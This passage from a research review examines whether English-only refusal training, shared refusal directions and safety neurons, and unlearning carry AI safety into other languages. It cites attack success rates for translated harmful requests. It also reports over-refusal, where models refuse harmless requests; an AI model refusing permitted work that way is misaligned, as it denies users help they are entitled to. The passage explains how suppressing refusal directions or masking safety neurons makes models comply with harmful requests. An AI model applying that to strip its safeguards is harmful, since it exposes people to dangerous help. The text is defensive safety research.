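Their measure leaves out irrelevant answers, though, and before training Llama 2 gave relevant answers to only 33% of requests in high-resource languages and 25% in low-resource languages. Multiplying the average share of answers that were relevant by the average share of those that were harmful gives a rough share of all answers that were harmful. In high-resource languages, it was about 26% for the original model and 32% for Llama 2 Chat, which refused far more often when its answers were relevant but gave relevant answers to 91% of requests. In low-resource languages, the share was about 20%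 both before and after SFT.

### English-only training in 12 European languages

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, by Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, provides the most direct test of English-only refusal training. They built RefusEU, a dataset of harmful questions in 12 European languages. The questions cover 14 kinds of harm, from fraud to weapons, and each has a refusal as the preferred answer and a harmful reply as the rejected one. Language models wrote the questions and answers.

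The researchers used these pairs for DPO on two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The released versions already refuse most harmful requests, leaving little room for improvement, so they started from altered copies that no longer refused most of them. They compared four mixes of training languages and tested each model on 1,400 new questions per language. They used two safety classifiers to assess the answers and GPT-4o-mini to resolve disagreements.

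The table gives average attack success rates. The high-resource group is English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The lower-resource group is Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Training languages | Pairs | 8B, high | 8B, lower | 70B, high | 70B, lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (altered copy) | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
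| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.8% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All 12 | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

English-only training on fewer than 3,000 examples cut the average attack success rate across the 11 non-English languages from 58.0% to 2.7% in the 8B model and from 66.7% to 5.6% in the 70B model.

The paper itself draws a more negative conclusion, that training only in English is "insufficient" for safety in other languages. The 70B model's results support this. After English-only training, the model still answered 19.8% of harmful questions unsafely in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, compared with 1.5% and 0.7% after training on all 12 languages. But the 12-language set contained 12 times as many pairs, and every model made three passes over its data, so the extra examples may have helped as much as the extra languages.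 A fairer comparison would use about 240 pairs per language, so that the total matched the English-only set.

The 8B results don't support the paper's conclusion. The paper says the mix of all 12 languages gave the lowest attack success for both models, but in its table that mix gave the 8B model the highest average of the four, at 3.5%, compared with 2.5% for English-only training. English-only training also did best on RTP-LX, where it cut the 8B model's unsafe answers from 18.1% to 1.0%. Small differences deserve little weight, however, because the paper gives two attack success rates for the original 8B model in Polish, 2.25% in one table and 13.21% in another.

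### English data against data in the same language

The researchers also trained the 8B model on one language at a time, with the same number of pairs for each, which removes the problem of unequal data. The table compares English training with training in the evaluation language. The last column gives language consistency after English training.

| Evaluation language | Attack success before | After English training | After training in that language | Answers in that language after English training |
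|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 26.2% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 44.6% |
| Italian | 64.3% | 2.9% | 4.7% | 84.1% |
| French | 49.7% | 4.3% | 1.1% | 95.1% |
| Spanish | 73.5% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 99.9% |
| Portuguese | 70.2% | 0.4% | 4.9% | 99.5% |
| Polish | 79.0% | 2.0% | 3.4% | 75.9% |
| Czech | 58.8% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 40.8% |
| Slovak | 62.1% | 3.6% | 5.0% | 23.4% |
| Slovenian | 58.2% | 2.1% | 1.6% | 43.7% |
| Lithuanian | 41.9% | 3.4% | 5.0% | 57.6% |
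| Latvian | 53.9% | 6.2% | 8.1% | 53.2% |

In seven of the 11 languages, training on English pairs made the model safer than training on pairs in the language itself. Transfer in the opposite direction was much weaker. After training on Latvian, the model answered 35% of English questions unsafely, and the attack success rate averaged 22% across the 11 languages other than Latvian.

The quality of the pairs may explain part of this. A researcher checked 100 pairs per language and found that the rejected answer was actually dangerous in 93% of the English pairs but only 63% of the Latvian ones. When the rejected answer is harmless, DPO has less contrast to learn from. Pair quality can't be the only reason, though, because the figure for French was also 63% and French was the best source language after English.

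### Did the models refuse by switching to English?

English-only training had a serious side effect, shown in the last column of the table. The share of the 8B model's answers to Slovak questions that were in Slovak fell from 74% to 23%. The paper doesn't break down the other answers by language, but most were probably in English, since all the refusals in the training data were. If the model refuses Slovak requests in English, it hasn't necessarily learned to refuse in Slovak.

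Switching languages can't explain all of the transfer. The 8B model answered almost every Spanish and Portuguese question in the right language, and attack success still fell from over 70% to 0.4%. The 70B model stayed in the right language nearly all the time and also improved greatly. But it did worst in Slovenian and Slovak, where the 8B model often switched. Switching may have made the 8B model safer, which would help explain why it beat the 70B model.

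Developers may decide that an English refusal is good enough. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, which the same paper tested, nearly always refuses harmful questions with the same English sentence, whatever language the question is in. Attacks on it succeeded less than 2% of the time in each of the 12 languages. A user who doesn't read English would be safe from harmful instructions but wouldn't learn why the model had refused, which would matter most for someone asking about self-harm.

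### How far do the RefusEU results go?

Meta had already trained both Llama models to refuse, and the altered copies probably kept much of that training. English DPO may have revived those refusals instead of teaching new ones. In the lower-resource languages, the released 8B model answered 18.5% of harmful questions unsafely and the English-trained copy only 3.3%, so DPO did more than restore the original behaviour. But the training questions came from the same process as the test questions, which gave the English-trained copy an advantage. Repeating the experiment on a base model with no safety training would show how much a model can learn from English refusals alone.

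RefusEU's languages are also easier than those in the early studies. Latvian has much less text online than English, but far more than Igbo or Hausa. RefusEU therefore doesn't contradict Shen and colleagues' finding that safety training barely helped in languages like Igbo and Hausa.

The biggest gap in this experiment is that the researchers didn't test for over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, even though every training pair rewards a refusal. They did give the models 50 ordinary tasks per language, such as rephrasing a sentence or writing a polite request, and had another model score the answers from 1 to 5. After English-only training, the 8B model's correctness score in the lower-resource languages fell from about 2 to 1.1. Some columns in the tables for correctness and fluency are identical, so these scores may contain errors. If the scores are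 right, the model became nearly useless for such tasks in those languages, although its multiple-choice exam scores hardly changed.

### A DPO baseline trained on four languages

Another experiment seems to show much weaker transfer. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared their own method with several others, including DPO, on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in ten languages. DPO lowered Qwen3-8B's average attack success rate only from 21.7% to 19.5%, and the Swahili rate stayed at 94.9%.

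Qin and colleagues trained the DPO baseline on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, with answers in the same languages, so these figures are not evidence about English-only tuning. They can still show whether training on those four languages helps in the other six. The table gives attack success before and after DPO for two of their models.

| Evaluation languages | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
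|---|---|---|
| The four training languages | 13.7% → 9.8% | 9.7% → 3.3% |
| Italian, Vietnamese, Korean and Thai | 11.8% → 9.5% | 16.1% → 2.9% |
| Javanese | 19.7% → 23.2% | 39.4% → 6.7% |
| Swahili | 94.9% → 94.9% | 69.5% → 53.3% |

The same data had very different effects on the two models. Llama 3 improved in every new language, though much less in Swahili. Qwen3 barely improved even in the languages it was trained on, so its small average drop is better evidence of how little DPO changed the model than of how well the training transfers.

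Llama 3's improvement came with a drop in average accuracy on multilingual exam questions, from 48% to 42%. In Swahili, accuracy fell from 36% to 17%. Random guessing on four-option questions would score 25%, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer.

Qin and colleagues' method suggests that Llama 3 was capable of refusing in Swahili. They gave a frozen copy of the model each request in both English and another language, and told it to reason in English before answering in the other language. They then trained the model to produce similar output from only the non-English version. One variant of this method cut attack success in Swahili from 69.5% to 4.1%, although the training data contained no Swahili. Limited Swahili text in pre-training evidently didn't make safe behaviour in Swahili impossible, at least for Llama 3, which is newer than the model Shen and colleagues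 trained.

### Is a nonsense answer safe?

Qwen3's 94.9% in Swahili includes incoherent and irrelevant answers, which Qin and colleagues count as successful attacks along with harmful ones. They give a breakdown only for their own method, one version of which left Qwen3 with a rate of 63.8%: 57.1% of all answers were invalid and 6.7% were unsafe. The unchanged 94.9% may therefore mostly reflect bad Swahili.

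A different scoring method can make the same weakness look like perfect safety. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 500 harmful requests in Hausa and counted all of its answers as refusals. In Qin and colleagues' test, the same model had an attack success rate of 99% in Swahili. The languages differ, but the scoring probably explains most of the gap. Lemofouet and colleagues asked their judge only whether each answer was safe or unsafe, so a garbled answer could count as safe because it gives no harmful help.

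Suppose a model gives 10 harmful answers, 20 clear refusals and 70 nonsensical responses. The attack success rate would be 80% under Qin and colleagues' scoring, 10% under Lemofouet and colleagues', and 33% under Shen and colleagues', which leaves out nonsense. A table of results for low-resource languages is therefore hard to interpret unless it reports nonsense separately.

### Refusing well in Hausa

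Lemofouet and colleagues trained their model on Hausa data, so they didn't test transfer from English, but their results show how little a refusal rate can reveal. They machine-translated 10,000 English preference examples into Hausa and had people correct 3,000 of them. They then compared SFT alone with SFT followed by DPO, using either the corrected examples or the full set. Google's Gemini judged the answers, including those to 200 harmless requests. The quality score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the model wrote its responses to harmful requests.

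| Version | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Quality of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 9.6% | 0.02 |
| SFT, 3,000 examples | 100% | 40.5% | 0.24 |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 100% | 24.5% | 0.35 |
| SFT and DPO, 3,000 examples | 100% | 11.0% | 0.02 |
| SFT and DPO, 10,000 examples | 100% | 11.0% | 0.04 |

All five versions of the model refused every harmful request in the test. SFT taught the model to write better refusals, but also to refuse many harmless requests. DPO brought over-refusal back down but lost nearly all of the gain in refusal quality.

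The DPO loss may explain this trade-off. It can fall without the preferred answer becoming more probable, so it doesn't directly reward fluent Hausa. The extra 7,000 pairs also helped DPO little, perhaps because both answers in each pair were safe and differed only in quality.

A model can also be unhelpful even if it rarely refuses harmless requests. The original model refused fewer than 10% of them but scored only 0.26 out of 1 for helpfulness, presumably because many of its other answers were too poor to be useful.

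### Newer models don't all fail in the same direction

The old pattern, in which models were safe in English but unsafe in translation, no longer holds for every model. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, October 2026) introduced MSafeTemp, a collection of harmful and harmless requests in up to 60 languages. To create the harmful requests, the researchers took 200 English ones from an existing benchmark, replaced the dangerous part of each with a placeholder, translated the rest and filled the gap with new dangerous terms. They filled the same gap with harmless terms to create requests for measuring over-refusal.

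| Model | Attack success, original English | Attack success, translated | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |

Olmo refused every original English request but answered 13.7% of the translated ones unsafely. Llama 3.3 failed most often in English, and did so again on a second set of 500 requests. Qwen3.5's rate of unsafe answers stayed below 1% throughout, so a model can be about as safe in 60 languages as in English.

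However, the English attack success column uses the original requests, while the translated versions contain new terms and sometimes new phrasing. Part of Olmo's increase could come from these changes rather than from the change of language. English versions of the refilled requests would be a better baseline.

An audit of released models also cannot isolate the effect of English-only training. Olmo and Qwen3.5 differ in their pre-training text and in the amount, type and languages of their safety training. Qwen3.5 might do well because English refusals transferred, or because its developers trained it to refuse in dozens of languages. Distinguishing these explanations requires an experiment that changes only the training language.

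Neuwinger and colleagues also wrote versions of the requests that referred to local groups, institutions and events. These lowered attack success for most models. But when the rest of the wording stayed the same, fewer than half of the requests on which models failed with either local or generic terms caused failures with both. A test made only of translations would therefore miss some failures.

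The team then trained several smaller models on its own data in 44 languages, and attack success fell almost as much in languages outside the training set. SFT cut Llama 3.1 8B's attack success rate from 15.9% to 1.7%, whereas in the detoxification experiments SFT raised toxicity. A model can learn to refuse by copying examples because a refusal is a distinctive response to a harmful request. SFT also raised Llama's over-refusal rate from 4.5% to 14.1%, and DPO then brought it down to 5.3%.

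### Over-refusal also varies by language

GPT-OSS-20B had a low attack success rate partly because it refused nearly a third of the harmless requests. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, since safety experts agreed that only 65% of the requests in a sample they reviewed were harmless. The ranking of the models is therefore more informative than the exact rate, as Qwen3.5 was given the same kind of requests and refused far fewer.

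The same change of context can also affect a model differently in two languages. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models on prompts that look risky but are meant to be harmless. Averaged over five topics, Llama 3.1 8B refused about 17% of them in French and 16% in German. When the researchers added a sentence placing the request in the work of a supreme court, the rates rose to 46% and 52%. The same sentence affected Apertus strongly in French but much less in German. A developer who tested Apertus for over-refusal only in French would have misjudged its behavior in German.

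Researchers could fill the main gap in the evidence on English-only refusal training by testing the English-trained RefusEU models on MSafeTemp's harmless requests and comparing their refusal rates with those of the models trained on other languages. If the English-trained models refused many harmless requests in Slovak or Latvian, their low attack success rates in those languages would be due less to recognising harm and more to refusing requests of any kind.

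## Do languages share the same internal refusal signal?

A model seems to use mostly the same refusal signal in the languages where it already refuses reliably. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found that a signal measured in German, Chinese or Thai affects refusals in the other languages they tested. In languages where models rarely refuse, the signal is often present but too weak to cause a refusal, and strengthening it doesn't always produce one.

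The signal is called a refusal direction. To calculate one, researchers run harmful and harmless requests through a model, record the residual stream at one layer and token position, and subtract one average from the other:

r = (average state on harmful requests) − (average state on harmless requests)

Suppose a model's stream has only two numbers, and harmful requests average (6, 3) while harmless ones average (2, 3). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives the direction (4, 0). The second number, which might stand for the request's language, cancels because it is the same in both groups. A new request's score is how far its state extends along this direction, so (5, 3) scores 5 and (1, 3) scores 1.

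This calculation compares harmful with harmless requests, so it may pick up the model's recognition of harm as well as its decision to refuse. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) make nearly the same measurement in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* and call the result a harmfulness direction.

### Languages where models refuse reliably

Wang and colleagues translated English prompts into 13 languages and compared the resulting refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The directions were roughly parallel across languages. To test whether refusals depended on them, the researchers suppressed the German, Chinese or Thai direction. Compliance with harmful requests rose to about 90% or more in the other languages where the models normally refused. Strengthening a direction reduced compliance. Adding the English direction brought Gemma's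 compliance with harmful requests to zero in most languages.

Yoruba was the exception. Adding the English direction lowered Gemma's compliance with harmful Yoruba requests only from 57% to 28%. Directions measured in Yoruba also had little effect on most other languages, though they worked better in Gemma, which refused more often in Yoruba than the other two models did.

If the directions are parallel, it is unclear why models comply with harmful requests more often outside English. Wang and colleagues argue that harmful and harmless requests form less distinct groups in other languages. They measure this with the silhouette score, which is higher when groups are compact and far apart. In Llama, it was 0.50 for English and 0.22 for German. But poor separation on this measure can't be the whole explanation, because Yoruba scored 0.32, better than German, yet Llama complied with 83% of harmful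 requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German.

### Languages where models rarely refuse

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the analysis on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with three new languages: Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik (a close relative of Persian). The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

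When a model already complies with 92% of requests, compliance can't rise much further, so Ivanova calculates how much of the remaining room each intervention used up:

effect = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

The table gives the share of the original refusals that disappeared for each combination. For example, suppressing the English direction raised compliance in Tajik from 92.0% to 99.1%, which is 7.1 of a possible 8 points, or 89%. A negative number means refusals became more common.

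| Direction measured in | Effect in English | Effect in Belarusian | Effect in Bashkir | Effect in Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 100% | 81% | 89% |
| Belarusian | 93% | 94% | 13% | 56% |
| Bashkir | 1% | 25% | −130% | −91% |
| Tajik | 30% | 63% | 6% | 0% |

The English and Belarusian directions transferred broadly, except that the Belarusian one had little effect in Bashkir. The Tajik direction removed almost two-thirds of the refusals in Belarusian, raising compliance from 24.7% to 71.9%. Ivanova's conclusion that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't reliably affect any language is therefore too strong for Tajik.

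Geometric similarity predicted these effects poorly. At the layer used for the test, the Bashkir and Tajik directions were both nearly at right angles to the English one, yet suppressing the Tajik direction raised English compliance from 4.9% to 33.2%. The Bashkir direction aligned better with the English one in later layers, and the Tajik direction did so in earlier layers, so comparing directions at a single layer can miss a signal that two languages share.

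The Bashkir and Tajik directions may look weak partly because of how they were measured. Ivanova follows the method of Wang and colleagues, which discards harmful prompts that the model seems unlikely to refuse and then averages over the rest. In a language where the model refuses only 8% of harmful prompts, few may remain, and an average over a few prompts is noisy.

The English direction doesn't have this problem, and adding it cut compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The model can evidently refuse many requests in these languages when the signal is strong enough. However, the study covers only one model, and Ivanova checked the machine translations using Russian, Turkish and Farsi rather than native knowledge of the three languages.

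### Shared safety neurons and pathways

*Who Transfers Safety?* looks for a common mechanism in another way, by identifying which individual neurons matter for safety in each language. Its neurons are rows or columns of attention matrices, unlike the feed-forward neurons in the research on toxicity.

The researchers estimated each neuron's importance from how much the model's output changed without it. A language's safety neurons rank in the top 3% of their layer by importance on jailbreak prompts with safe answers, but not on ordinary tasks. Shared safety neurons, which are safety neurons in both English and another language, make up less than 0.3% of the total.

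The team tested whether these neurons matter by masking them (switching them off) and comparing the result with masking random neurons. The table gives average attack success rates in languages other than English. AdvBench-x is a set of translated harmful instructions.

| Model and test | Nothing masked | Random neurons masked | Shared safety neurons masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-x | 18.1% | 18.4% | 27.6% |
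| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 22.1% | 23.1% | 34.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench-x | 34.3% | 34.4% | 40.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MultiJail | 35.1% | 36.5% | 40.7% |

The shared neurons clearly contribute to refusals in several languages. Masking them raised attack success by 6 to 12 points, compared with 26 to 37 points for masking all of a language's safety neurons. These figures don't match the paper's claim that the two do about the same damage. Only the second range includes English, but the gap is large enough to suggest that safety neurons that aren't shared also matter a great deal.

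*Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) looks for safety pathways, which are links between feed-forward neurons in adjacent layers. A link counts as a safety pathway if its two neurons tend to be active together more on harmful requests than on harmless ones, or if changing the first neuron has a large effect on the second. Masking the pathways that English shares with other languages raised the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-8B from 32.5% to 91.7% on AdvBench-x, while masking random pathways made almost no difference. In Llama 3.1 8B, masking the shared pathways raised the rate from 31.4% to 52.7%.

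Masking all of Qwen's safety pathways, including the shared ones, raised attack success less, to 82.7%. The effects of individual pathways evidently aren't additive, so the size of the increase doesn't measure how much of the refusal mechanism all languages share.

The overlap may also depend on the kind of request. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports that models that also process images show moderate overlap between languages, and that they rely more on language-specific neurons when the danger is mainly in the image.

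### Does training the English safety components help other languages?

Both teams then trained only the English safety neurons or pathways, which make up less than 1% of each model's parameters. They used harmful requests with safe answers, in English and in translation, and also trained a version on English data alone. The table gives average attack success rates on AdvBench-x, then on MultiJail.

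| Parts trained and model | Before training | English data only | English and translated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, Gemma 2 9B | 7.8%, 10.9% | 42.9%, 23.5% | 0.3%, 1.6% |
| Neurons, Qwen3-8B | 15.6%, 19.9% | 12.2%, 21.7% | 1.1%, 8.8% |
| Neurons, Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2%, 31.5% | 7.2%, 11.0% | 0.2%, 2.2% |
| Pathways, Gemma 2 9B | 3.8%, 12.3% | 1.2%, 3.9% | 0.2%, 2.3% |
| Pathways, Qwen3-8B | 22.8%, 15.2% | 5.9%, 23.4% | 1.8%, 8.3% |

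Adding translated data gave the best result every time. English data alone helped Llama a lot but helped Qwen3-8B little or not at all on MultiJail in either study. In the pathway study, English-only training seems to have made Qwen3-8B worse on MultiJail, but the starting figures for AdvBench-x and MultiJail may have been swapped. Another table in that paper, with a slightly different set of languages, gives 14.4% for AdvBench-x and 28.1% for MultiJail. If the starting figures were swapped, English-only training left the MultiJail figure almost unchanged, at 22.8% before and 23.4% after.

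Gemma is harder to explain, because English-only training made it much less safe in one study and safer in the other. The teams trained different parts of the model and used different learning rates, and it is unclear which difference mattered. Both used a form of SFT, so English DPO might still transfer better. It worked well on the European languages that Krasnodębska and colleagues tested.

The translated examples also seem to have mattered more than the choice of neurons. Training random neurons on translated data cut the success rate of attacks on Llama in AdvBench-x to 5.2%, compared with 7.2% for training the English safety neurons on English data. Across the three models and two tests, random neurons with translated data did better in five of six comparisons.

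Training can still help a language that isn't in the data. In the February study, Llama was trained on English and several other languages, but not Bengali. The success rate of attacks in Bengali still fell, from 66–73% across the two tests to 13–15%.

Small differences in these results may be unreliable because GPT-4o judged the answers. When Miao and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a second automatic judge, the two agreed on 97% of English answers but only 65% of Swahili ones.

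### Why overlap isn't enough

Two languages can use the same parameters without benefiting from the same changes to them. Miao and colleagues show this with an approximation for a small training step. If the step changes only the English safety parameters, the change in another language's safety loss is about

−η (g_en · g_other + α‖g_other‖²)

- g_en and g_other are the gradients of the English loss and the other language's loss on the parameters that both languages use.
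- η is the learning rate.
- α is the weight on training data in the other language, which is zero in English-only training.

With English data alone, only the first term remains, so the other language benefits only if the two gradients point in partly the same direction. Suppose English and Swahili share two parameters, with gradients of (3, 1) and (1, −3). The dot product is 3 × 1 + 1 × (−3) = 0, so English training would change both parameters but barely affect safety in Swahili. Adding Swahili data with a weight of 1 would add 1² + (−3)² = 10 to the sum in brackets and so lower the Swahili loss.

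### Is the refusal mechanism missing or inactive?

A shared signal can explain why training a model to refuse in English often makes it refuse in German or Polish, but a harmful request in Tajik may not activate that signal. A model that complies in Tajik may have a refusal mechanism that the request fails to trigger, or it may lack part of the mechanism. In the second case, it might not recognise the request as harmful, or it might recognise the harm but have no working connection between that recognition and a refusal in Tajik.

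Suppose a model refuses any request with a harm score above 5. In English, harmful requests score 8 and harmless ones 2. In Swahili, they score 4 and −1. The score separates the two kinds of Swahili request perfectly, yet the model refuses neither. Adding 2 to every Swahili score would fix this without teaching the model anything new about harm.

Aziz and colleagues found a similar pattern in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models refused an average of 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages but only 43.9% in six low-resource ones: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. A direction calculated from the high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless requests in the low-resource ones. In most languages, a random harmful request had a better than 85% chance of scoring above a random harmless one, even in some where the model usually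 complied with harmful requests. But harmful requests in low-resource languages tended to score lower, and the researchers had to add more of the direction to get the most refusals.

Adding the direction to every request could also make a model refuse harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues therefore built a small classifier to decide when to add it, and adjusted the classifier using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 9.8% to 12.7%. This is good evidence that the mechanism was present but inactive for many of the requests.

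The remaining failures had different causes in different models. In Gemma, 94% of them occurred because the classifier labeled a harmful request harmless. In Qwen, 68% occurred even though the classifier labeled the request correctly and the intervention added the direction. Qwen's refusal rate for harmful requests in Amharic rose only from 4% to 32%. Either a later part of the mechanism was missing or this one direction wasn't enough to activate it.

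Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, offer some evidence about that later part. They studied Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages, in English and five Indian languages. Halfway through the model, the directions for harm in English and the Indian languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. But the changes that accompanied an actual refusal came later and were nearly at right angles to the harm direction.

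Halfway through the model's layers, English and each Indian language shared five to seven of their ten most harm-related experts. By the last layer, they shared no more than two. The languages therefore seem to share a way of recognizing harm, while producing a refusal depends more on the language. The model did most of its reasoning in English script even when the request was in an Indian language, which may make recognition look more universal than it is in other models.

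Models may also fail to recognize harm in the languages they handle worst. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) found that harm was barely detectable in the late layers of three models when requests were in Yoruba or Zulu.

Distinguishing these cases takes several tests on the same requests.

| Result in the weak language | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The model can't answer harmless questions on the same topics | It doesn't understand the language well enough |
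| It understands them, but no detector can separate harmful from harmless requests | Recognition of harm is missing |
| A detector can separate them, and strengthening the signal produces clear refusals | The mechanism is inactive |
| A detector can separate them, but strengthening the signal doesn't produce refusals | A later part of the mechanism is missing or needs a different signal |

The second test should include a detector trained in the weak language, because the model might represent harm in that language along a different direction than it does in English. The tests that strengthen the signal should also use a random direction of equal size as a control. In Sarvam-30B, adding the harm direction restored refusals for 65% of the harmful requests that the model had answered, while adding a random direction did so for about 13%.

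Researchers also need to test models on harmless requests at every stage. Before any intervention, Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba but also 39.8% of harmless ones, so most of its refusals had little to do with harm. The first figure alone would have suggested a partly working safety mechanism.

Because these measurements come from released models, they can't show whether English-only training creates the shared signal. Researchers could find out by measuring a base model's harm directions in each language before and after training it to refuse in English alone. If the directions were already parallel before training, English training would mainly connect refusals to a recognition of harm the model had learned in pre-training. Including Tajik or Amharic would show whether that connection carries over to languages where the signal is weak.

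## Does unlearning hazardous knowledge in English remove it elsewhere?

Unlearning in English sometimes seems to remove hazardous knowledge in other languages, but the evidence is thin. After researchers used English text and a method called RMU to remove hazardous biology knowledge from models, the models did about as badly on translated questions as on English ones. A model put through gradient ascent, another unlearning method, still answered many questions correctly in Hindi. Neither study checked how well the models could answer in the other languages before unlearning.

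Removing knowledge is a stricter aim than discouraging an output, because hazardous facts that survive in one language are available to anyone who can translate the answer. Reducing toxic text in 16 languages, by contrast, is useful even if a 17th hardly changes. Suppose a model scores 25%, the score expected from guessing, on a four-option test of hazardous knowledge in 16 languages, and 65% in a 17th. Its average is about 27%, close to guessing, even though the knowledge is still available in the 17th language.

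The ideal test would compare the unlearned model with one that never saw the material. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls the latter the retain model, trained from scratch on everything except the forget set. Retraining a large model for every test would cost too much, and hazardous facts appear in many parts of the pre-training text, so tests of hazardous knowledge usually compare the unlearned model with random guessing instead.

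### How the methods work

The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs SFT in reverse. It makes each text y in the forget set less probable by minimising

loss = log π(y|x)

This loss has no lower limit. Cutting the text's probability from 1% to 0.01% lowers the loss by about 4.6, and cutting it again to 0.0001% lowers it by the same amount. Training therefore keeps changing the model long after it has stopped producing the text, and these changes can ruin the rest of its writing.

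Gradient difference adds ordinary training on a retain set:

loss = log π(y_f|x_f) − λ log π(y_r|x_r)

Here f marks text from the forget set, r marks text from the retain set, and λ sets the weight of the retain set. If the retain set is all in English, the loss does not directly protect the model's abilities in Korean.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) is DPO without the preferred answer. It keeps only the text to avoid:

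loss = −(2/β) log σ(−β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)])

As in DPO, π₀ is a frozen copy of the original model and β is a constant. Each text starts with the same influence on training as in gradient ascent, but that influence shrinks as the text becomes less probable. With β at 0.1, it falls to 24% of its starting value when the log-ratio reaches −20, and to about 1% at −50. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) describes NPO as a way to prevent the collapse into gibberish that gradient ascent often causes. SimNPO is a variant that drops the reference model. Researchers often add a retain term to gradient ascent and NPO, as *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) does.

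Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's internal state instead of the probability of particular words:

loss = ‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

- h(x) is the residual stream at one chosen layer when the model reads text x.
- h₀(x) is the same state in the frozen original model.
- u is a fixed random direction, and c sets how far along it to push.
- α is the weight on the retain set.
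- ‖·‖² is the squared distance between two states.

Suppose a sentence about engineering viruses gives the state (2, 5), and c·u is (−6, 1). The forget part of the loss starts at 8² + 4² = 80, and training lowers it by moving the state towards (−6, 1). The states for all other hazardous sentences move towards the same point, so later layers receive little usable information. The retain part of the loss keeps the states for harmless text where they were.

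Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of particular English words, and a Hindi sentence that states the same fact contains none of them. These methods can affect Hindi only if they change weights that the model also uses for Hindi. RMU should carry over if the Hindi sentence produces activations similar to the English one's at the layer RMU targets. However, in a test on mostly planted facts, RMU transferred least of three methods (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026, *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*).

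### A stand-in for hazardous knowledge

A public test of how to build a biological weapon would help people build one, so Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), wrote questions about knowledge that is close to the dangerous material or leads up to it. According to *ICCU* (2026), the current version has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, each with four options.

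At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the team excluded any that experts flagged as sensitive. It kept 122 of the excluded biology questions as a private test. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which supports using WMDP as a proxy. Li, Pan and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that a high score doesn't prove a model is dangerous. It might recall the facts but be unable to combine them into a plan.

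The team also used WMDP to test unlearning. For biology, the forget set was research papers and the retain set was English Wikipedia articles, so the experiment was a form of English-only tuning. An early version of RMU, which pushed the model's state from "expert" towards "novice" instead of in a random direction, cut Zephyr 7B's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%. Its score on MMLU, the general exam, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

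MMLU can miss a lot of damage, though. Diamant and colleagues also tested models on 100 safe questions close to the hazardous material, such as how a virus works.

| Model and method | WMDP biology | MMLU | Safe questions on related topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 69.1% | 60.1% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B, RMU | 25.0% | 40.2% | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B, NPO | 29.5% | 49.0% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B, SimNPO | 26.1% | 37.1% | 29% |
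| Zephyr 7B, original | 65.9% | 58.7% | 98% |
| Zephyr 7B, RMU | 31.7% | 57.6% | 47% |
| Zephyr 7B, NPO | 25.3% | 42.3% | 26% |
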